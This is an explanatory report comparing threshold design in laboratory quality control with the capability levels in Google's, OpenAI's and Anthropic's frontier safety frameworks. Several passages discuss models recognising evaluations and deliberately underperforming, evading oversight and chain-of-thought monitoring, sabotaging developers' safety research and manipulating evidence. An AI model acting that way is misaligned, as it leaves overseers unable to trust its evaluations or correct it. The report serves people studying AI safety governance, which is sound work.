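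*Handbook of Internal Quality Control* (Magnusson, Hovind and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chemical laboratory uses warning limits and action limits. The laboratory measures its customers' samples alongside a control sample that should always give about the same result. In one example, the control sample averages 59.2 micrograms of zinc per litre, with a standard deviation of 4%. The warning limits are 54.5 and 63.9, and the action limits are 52.1 and 66.3.

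If a control result falls outside the action limits, the laboratory normally reports nothing and, where possible, reanalyses every sample since the last good control. If the result falls between the warning and action limits, the laboratory may still report, unless one of the previous two control results fell in the same band on the same side, in which case the two together count as an alarm.

When nothing is wrong, about 4.6% of results fall outside the warning limits and 0.27% outside the action limits. The two-out-of-three rule adds another 0.27%, for a total false alarm rate of 0.54%.

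Magnusson and colleagues also report simulations in which the average shifts by one standard deviation. A chart with both limits raises an alarm on about 7% of measurements. A chart with only action limits can match this rate if its limits move in to 2.5 standard deviations, but on a normal distribution it then produces false alarms 1.2% of the time. The chart with both limits therefore detects the shift equally well with fewer than half the false alarms, because it also uses the weak evidence in the middle band.

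A false alarm also becomes more likely as the number of tests grows. If the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 0.54% when a laboratory measures one substance to 10.3% when it measures 20. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that runs 20 evaluations on a model and acts on any one alarm, although evaluations of related abilities are likely to be correlated, which would lower the chance.

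Some specialists now oppose warning limits. Medical laboratories once rejected a run whenever a control fell outside two standard deviations, which caused false rejections 9% of the time with two controls and 14% with three. Rules published in 1981 made this limit a warning to check other, stricter rules. Westgard (2025), in *When is it time to Wean yourself off Warning Rules?*, recommends dropping even the warning, because software can check the stricter rules on every result. He describes a laboratory with about 100 warnings a day, enough for staff to grow used to them.

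Westgard's own comparison gives warning rules more support than his advice does. For the most precise methods, adding a warning rule causes more false alarms without catching more errors. For methods of middling precision, one such rule catches 8% more errors but also causes 1% more false rejections. This fits the invented example, where the middle band was worth less when the test was more precise. AI evaluations are closer to the imprecise end, so the case against warnings in a modern laboratory does not easily apply to them.

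Control charts do not account for base rates or the size of the harm. The three-standard-deviation limit is a convention, and *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the false-alarm rate behind it "purely arbitrary". NIST leaves managers to choose a limit based on how much risk they will accept. In the invented example, limits two and three standard deviations above the harmless average would be at 70 and 80. The lower limit would produce only about 20 false alarms, but it would miss half of the dangerous models.

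A factory can accept a high rate of misses because a lasting fault will probably show up in a later sample. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if a later test finds a danger, so it has more reason to derive its cut-offs from the harm a miss would cause, even if its estimate of that harm is rough.

### How wide the safety buffer should be

A cut-off based on today's score applies only to today's model, and developers may later train it further or find ways to get more out of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that companies cannot run evaluations constantly. They therefore rely on a safety buffer below the serious level, measured in months or in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better methods.

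The buffer has to cover two things, growth between tests and whatever ability the testers failed to draw out:

safety buffer = g × T + e

early-warning level = serious level − safety buffer

Here g is the expected growth in capability per month, T is the number of months between tests, and e is the elicitation shortfall, the difference between what the model can do and what the testers got it to do.

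In another invented case, heavy safeguards must be in place by the time capability reaches 80 on a new scale. Capability grows by 2 points a month, the company tests every four months, and its testers typically score it 5 points too low. The buffer is 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, so the early-warning level is a measured score of 67.

If growth doubles to 4 points a month, the buffer should be 4 × 4 + 5 = 21 and the early-warning level 59. If the company leaves the level at 67, a model that scores 66.9 triggers nothing, although its real ability is nearly 72. It reaches 80 after about two months, and by the next test it is at nearly 88. The company could instead keep the level at 67 and test every two months, which would keep the buffer at 4 × 2 + 5 = 13. Reducing the 5-point shortfall would take better testers, or more time and computing power for them, rather than more frequent tests.

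If safeguards take three months to build after a warning, the company has to add three months of growth to the buffer, which is 6 points at the original rate. The buffer also needs a margin for faster growth, because the formula uses the average, which actual growth will exceed about half the time. If growth over four months averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 3, another 5 points would cover about 95% of cases.

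Google DeepMind's own framework sets "alert thresholds" on this principle, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the framework did not explain its safety buffer. Without g, T and e, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has widened its buffer to keep up with faster progress.

The formula assumes that weaker abilities appear before dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how this assumption could fail. A dangerous ability might emerge without the weaker ones testers expected first, in which case no buffer would give warning. A better elicitation method could also improve the weaker and the dangerous abilities at once, so a model could cross both levels on the same day. In the formula, that would be a sudden increase in e, which the company would discover only when it happened.

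A company can rely less on a single early sign by spreading its tests across levels of difficulty. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models testing mathematically, recommends dividing effort between tests for the most dangerous abilities and tests close to what current models can do. This limits how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed. The paper also warns that competition between companies may keep them from acting on sound test results.

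### When nobody knows the numbers

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the inputs for AI. Companies do not have hundreds of models already labelled harmless or dangerous, so they cannot draw the two bell curves. The losses are as hard to estimate as the inputs to a risk threshold. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

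In the invented example, a model scoring 60 gets the light response under the original assumptions, no response if only 1% of models are dangerous, and the heavy response if a dangerous release does ten times as much harm. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten on either the share of models that are dangerous or the harm from releasing one, so a company that published a cut-off to the nearest point would be claiming precision it did not have.

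The shape of the distribution matters too, especially for the upper cut-off, which depends on how often harmless models get unusually high scores. NIST gives an example of skewed data in which the chance of a false alarm above the upper limit is 0.9% instead of about 0.1%. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which could make low scores misleading. If a fifth of the dangerous models in the example scored like harmless ones, about three times as many dangerous models would fall below 54. The company would see slightly fewer alarms and might conclude that its models had become safer.

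Justifying two tiers takes much less information than deciding where to put them. The light response costs 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 units, for each full unit of protection, and the heavy one costs 20 ÷ 0.95, or about 21. As long as the light response is cheaper on this measure, it becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger than the heavy one. This holds for any base rate, any shape of the curves and any harm large enough to make the heavy response worthwhile at all. A company can often judge which of two safeguards gives more protection for its cost, even if it can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

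Even with better data, someone would have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a value judgement and favour a larger margin of safety where harm is severe and irreversible. In the invented example, a loss of 100 units is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, but some regulators give large accidents more weight than that. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted probability of an accident that kills 100 people is a hundredth of that for one that kills 10. An AI company that took the same view would set both cut-offs lower than the levels that minimise expected loss, and would accept more false alarms as a result.

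## Early-warning and critical capability levels in AI evaluations

AI companies mostly describe dangerous abilities in words, so they run many tests for each one and then judge whether a model has it. The most detailed two-level design is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The framework is voluntary, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so both its lower and upper levels depend on the company's own commitment.

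### Significant harm and severe harm

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below some CCLs to cover harm that is significant but not severe.

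The two levels can have similar definitions, as they do for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both concern a model that helps people with low to medium resources. The model reaches the CCL if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the TCL if it creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google measures the help against a world without generative AI, so a model doesn't fall below the level just because a rival has released a similar one.

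The Frontier Risk review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out that the framework gives no practical way to distinguish significant harm from severe harm. A tester who concluded that a model could help with an attack that kills 50 people would not know which level the model had reached.

Only some dangers have both levels. Cyber attacks and harmful manipulation have a CCL but no TCL. For loss of human control over AI, Google pairs a TCL for "stealth and situational awareness" with two CCLs for AI research, so the TCL and the CCLs measure different abilities. A model reaches the TCL when it is aware enough of its circumstances, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. One CCL covers models that can greatly accelerate AI research, and the other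 covers models that can fully automate it. A model could in principle reach one of these CCLs without reaching the TCL, whereas a concentration of lead cannot exceed a higher threshold without also exceeding the lower one.

TCLs also differ from the "alert thresholds" that Google sets slightly below its CCLs as early warnings. A TCL marks a danger that needs managing even if no later model reaches the CCL. Biology therefore has three levels. Google does not give their order, but the TCL is presumably the lowest, with the alert threshold between it and the CCL.

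### One model from first test to release

Suppose Google has trained a new model that is unusually good at biology. Before first releasing it outside the company, Google assesses its dangerous abilities, mainly through "early warning evaluations" built around specific threats. Testers are meant to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, because people who later build on it will do the same.

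The model performs well enough to reach the alert threshold for the biological CCL. Google designs this threshold to flag when the CCL might be reached before the next assessment, which is why the formula given earlier includes a safety buffer. The threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also draw on expert opinion and other information.

Google then examines how close the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, bringing in outside experts "as needed". It uses the findings to develop a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

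A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. If a high score on a test turns out to be weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, every later model will set off the same alarm, and staff will learn to ignore it. But fixed limits are supposed to stop a company from moving a limit after a model has crossed it. Google says the purpose of a change is to keep the safety buffer appropriate. It does not commit to publishing the old and new thresholds or to getting outside approval, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a change fixed a bad threshold or just suited the company.

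Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL, according to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses such documents. Google said it was continuing to apply safeguards in that area.

If further tests show that the biology model has reached the CCL itself, Google develops safeguards and has testers try to get around them. It then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. An internal body must find this risk acceptable before Google releases the model.

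That body may consider how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It may also consider competitors, which the definition of the CCL leaves out. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if two companies both follow it, each can cite the other's weak safeguards as grounds for relaxing its own.

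Google repeats the full assessment when a later version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk, rather than for every version. It may also run lighter tests to check that the model remains below the levels. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the internal body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a level.

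### What only the upper level adds

A model that reaches the biological TCL goes through much the same process as one that reaches the CCL, including safeguards and a decision on residual risk. The CCL adds several requirements and recommendations.

| Step | At a TCL | At a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold below the level | Not part of the design | Yes |
| Safeguards and residual-risk decision before release | Yes, in proportion to the lower harm | Yes |
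| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model's weights | Whatever Google judges adequate | A recommended security level, or whatever Google judges adequate |
| Sharing information with governments | No stated aim | An aim, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

A safety case is a structured argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks linked to a CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. British nuclear operators submit similar documents to a regulator that can reject them and withhold a licence, whereas Google's own staff decide whether its safety case is good enough. Frontier Risk notes that the framework doesn't make clear who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

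The recommended security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND. For biological, cyber and manipulation CCLs, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4, provided the whole industry adopts it. These recommendations are advisory even for Google, which may decide that lower security is adequate, for instance because competitors apply the same level to similar models.

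For most dangers, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model at the biological CCL can remain in training or internal use without them, provided its weights are secure enough. The rule for AI research and loss of control also covers high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build the company's security systems, because a model that evades oversight could do damage even if it is never released.

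### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Google separates its levels by the scale of the harm, while OpenAI separates its two levels by whether the model creates new pathways to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while "Critical" capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it.

In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at High if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making one without a person. High therefore looks closer to Google's CCL than to its TCL, because both describe people of limited means causing severe harm. Treating the two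 companies' lower levels as equivalent would understate the danger of a model at OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level in cyber security. The paper describes a model at this level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

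The levels also differ in when safeguards are due. A model at High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. If a model reaches High in biology halfway through training, OpenAI can finish training it and prepare the safeguards for release. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might be stolen or do harm from inside the laboratory. Google's biological CCL has no equivalent rule for training, apart from securing the weights.

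*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also argued that the framework was not much of a commitment unless it stated how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards suffice.

OpenAI had also removed Low and Medium, the two levels below High and Critical in its first framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, acknowledges that Low and Medium had little practical effect, but still describes their removal as a loss because they let people compare models before any reached High. Google did the opposite a year later by adding TCLs, and unlike Low and Medium, these came with duties.

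Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical cyber level. The company was still using both labels in the autumn. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

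OpenAI has begun to tie safeguards to stages of a model's life as well as to capability levels. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published later in November, describes separate stages for research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration. If these practices last, safeguards will apply during development even if unreliable tests fail to detect Critical capability.

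None of this makes either level a legal requirement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements.

### When tests cannot rule a danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said that improving test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" the possibility. It called the decision precautionary.

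According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe it for dangerous advice, and gave it long virology tasks. It also tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons and whether it could get past the screening that suppliers apply to DNA orders. Good performance on all of these tests would still not prove that a novice could produce a working weapon, because laboratory work can fail in ways that a written plan does not reveal.

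OpenAI did the same in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High in biology, although it stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cyber security.

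These decisions reverse the burden of proof. Normally, a company would add safeguards once tests showed that a model had reached a capability level. Under a precautionary designation, it adds them unless tests show that the model has not reached that level. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company treats a dangerous ability as shown when its probability is above 80% and as ruled out when it is below 5%. If the probability were 30%, the company would add safeguards only under the precautionary designation.

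Biological tests are likely to leave many models in that middle range, because a conclusive test would have novices make a real weapon with the model's help, which no company can responsibly do. If companies had to wait for that kind of proof before adding safeguards, they would add them only after an attack. As with the light response in the previous section, a response that is much less burdensome than the harm can be worth making even when the harm is unlikely.

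One weakness of the reversal is that "cannot rule out" has no probability attached. One company might use the phrase at a 2% chance of danger and another at 40%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision to activate ASL-3. Because the decision was precautionary, the evaluations didn't need to show that the model was dangerous, but they did need to be capable of showing that it wasn't. If a set of tests can never clear a capable model, the company will designate every later model too, whether or not it is dangerous.

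A designation can also come before firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, 25 days before it concluded that the model had reached that level. This single case comes from cybersecurity, where testers can try the model on real software, so it can't show how often suspicions about biology would prove correct. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes preliminary screening signals from confirmed determinations of risk.

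Google used weaker wording for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyber attacks and biological information, or the TCL for stealth. It added safeguards in response. Because an alert threshold is meant to detect when a model is approaching a CCL, the wording alone does not show whether Google treated the model as having reached that threshold, which would require a safety case. The wording is even less clear for stealth, because the definition of that TCL already depends on what Google cannot rule out.

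After a company designates a model at the lower level, it must still decide whether the model has reached the upper one, which is harder. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the upper one. If Anthropic applied precautionary reasoning to the upper threshold too, it would need positive evidence that the model falls short of it. A low score on a demanding test can provide this evidence, but only if the model performed as well as it could and the test measures the right ability.

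### Why a test can mislead

Many capability evaluations are most useful for ruling out danger. A model that fails basic questions about viruses probably can't guide anyone through making one, but answering them all correctly doesn't prove that a model can. Once most new models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes ordinary models from dangerous ones.

Bayes' rule shows how much information is lost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that 99% of dangerous models pass a knowledge test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 52%. If general progress means that 90% of harmless models pass a few years later, a pass raises the probability only to 11%, and staff who still treat a pass as an alarm will flag almost every model.

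The company can write a harder test, but harder tests tend to be slower and more expensive. A trial that measures how much the model helps people also needs enough participants to distinguish the model's effect from differences in their skill. The industry's methods are still changing quickly, so Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes itself as a snapshot of current practice.

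Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, a score below the model's real ability. Google acknowledges that other groups may put significantly more effort into drawing out abilities than it puts into assessing them, and says its evaluations must therefore be conservative. This is difficult because testers would have to estimate how much better others could do.

Google considers AI research an exception because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into it than the company does. Google can therefore observe how much its models speed up its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although models were automating some parts of it. Evidence from real work avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it arrives late. A model reaches the lower of Google's two CCLs for AI research when it "has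 been used" to accelerate progress substantially. By the time Google can confirm this, the acceleration has already happened, so only the alert threshold can give the company time to prepare.

Models that recognise tests and hide their capabilities are harder to evaluate, because better questions and more effort may not help. thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of evaluations than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affected its results. Google's report on Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN tests.

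This problem is most serious for the stealth TCL, because that level partly measures the ability to recognise a test. A model well above the level could be the most able to appear below it. The framework also lets Google accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. But if Google learns about those inclinations from tests, the model may recognise those tests too.

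Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs that it has noticed it is being tested or is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if it writes down an intention to cheat rather than omitting it. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat monitoring when motivated to, but this hurts its performance on hard tasks. That gives testers some reassurance about abilities that require long reasoning, but less about abilities that don't.

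Companies have responded by relying more on overall judgement. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". thezvi sees a general trend towards running various tests and then judging how the results look. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails in one that only wants to appear safe. He found the three major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complained that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's report meant. An outsider who can't interpret the scores can't check whether a model was below the upper level. Since the frameworks are voluntary, the company's own assessment usually determines which safeguards apply.

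## What AI companies commit to and the stricter measures they only recommend

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains the company's own plan and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Before 2026, it instead contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Under that commitment, Anthropic had to wait until the safeguards were ready, regardless of what its competitors did.

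Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with a table. For each capability threshold, one column lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and the next lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" for every frontier developer. The recommendations call for stronger measures at the same thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own, so they are advisory even for Anthropic.

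The gap between what a company commits to and what it recommends can vary by threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. One covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the work of the people relying on them. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendations for these two. It makes no such prediction for the other two, which cover novel weapons and automated research.

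### Novel chemical and biological weapons

A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. For Anthropic, this means letting a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19.

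Anthropic plans to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. ASL-3 relies on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It also includes exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), and security controls against theft of the model's weights. The company will also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

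Under the stricter recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, which ranks security by the attackers a developer could expect to keep out. Level 3 corresponds to criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 to the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations, and level 5 to those organisations' top-priority operations.

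The two columns therefore concern different attackers. The threshold describes a well-funded team, but Anthropic built ASL-3 mainly against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise", according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers it covers. Anthropic may do more at the higher threshold, but the words "at least as strong" don't require it to.

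### Automated research and development

The threshold for automated research covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. It could apply to research in energy, robotics or weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Faster progress in AI research could quickly produce the other dangers too. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

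Anthropic reaches the threshold if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the company would "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

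Double the rate means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together multiply a model's effective scale by nine. If progress runs at f times the baseline rate, then:

growth in effective scale per year = 9^f

Doubling the rate gives 9², or 81 times. An acceleration of 1.5 gives only 27 times, so a modest error in estimating f greatly changes the result.

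Anthropic has had to redefine this threshold repeatedly. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of past progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified progress in capabilities instead, according to Anthropic's policy page. Staff using the company's most capable internal model told the evaluation organisation METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If those informal estimates were even roughly right, Anthropic would have met a productivity threshold well before one based on capabilities.

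Version 3.4 also excluded the case where progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI tools kept it at its old pace. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold would not be met, because the overall trend might just continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

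The two columns for this threshold compare as follows:

| Concern | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Ambitious research projects on security; internal jailbreak testing that outperforms its reward programme for outsiders | A strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; security close to RAND's level 4 |
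| Insiders | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour | Protection that holds against malicious staff with the fullest access, up to the chief executive |
| The models themselves | Systematic tests of how Claude, its family of models, tends to behave | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the chance that they have manipulated the evidence |
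| Outside checks | Risk reports that at least one independent party reviews | Third parties that decide whether a developer's argument is good enough |

Anthropic's column mostly lists work to do rather than results to achieve, which is what the recommendations state. The company could finish every project and keep perfect records, and a foreign intelligence service could still be able to steal its model weights. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but says it cannot, by itself, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

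Google's recommendation of level 4 for fully automated AI research likewise depends on the whole industry adopting it. This condition makes sense for theft, because strong security at one company achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable model from a competitor. It makes less sense for threats from insiders and from the models themselves. A model that sabotages its developer's safety research does the same damage there regardless of other companies' security.

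### Delays that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out the circumstances in which Anthropic still commits to delaying its work. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors at or near this level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

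A milder commitment applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each about three months from a highly capable model, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Anthropic would then have no significant lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so neither of its commitments to delay would apply. This situation is plausible, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

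The commitments also leave Anthropic free to continue when it is uncertain about competitors, because they require clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their plans secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitments apply. Under a precautionary designation, such as the one it made for Claude Opus 4, uncertainty about a model is instead a reason to add safeguards.

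In its policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when nothing in the appendix requires a pause. This leaves the decision to Anthropic, so outsiders could not show that it had broken a promise if it decided not to pause.

### Self-graded goals and outside review

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap falls between the firm commitments and the recommendations. It is a published list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one simply because it cannot reach it.

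In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It said it had moderate confidence of success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. The company had compared an automated system with reward programmes that tested its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

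A goal with a target date and a stated comparison is much easier to check than a promise to improve. But Anthropic itself chose the comparison, ran it and judged the result. Other goals have been less demanding. In April the company marked its goal of launching ambitious security research projects as achieved because it had launched them, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

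Anthropic has firmer reporting duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must acknowledge significant risks even if competitors' models already pose similar ones. If the company relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

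External review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete report and publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic largely controls whether the compulsory rule applies, because it decides whether a model is highly capable and whether the report's redactions are significant.

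In August 2026, Anthropic judged that none of its models had crossed the threshold, so its rules did not require a review of that month's report. It still invited METR to review the report and gave it a private version along with other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had read the evidence the same way in August, its rules would have required a review of any significantly redacted report.

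### The argument over the pause pledge

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and it loses its influence over the rest of the industry.

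The company also gives practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had also moved slowly on safety.

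Some of the safeguards also seemed unachievable. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old pledge by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI partly accepts this reasoning. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. It values the new roadmaps and risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

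The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is a major one. A commitment that lapses when a competitor is close behind will rarely stop a company from doing what it wants. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of abandoning its promises while its own work drives the race. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, says Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for laws that make its competitors do the same.

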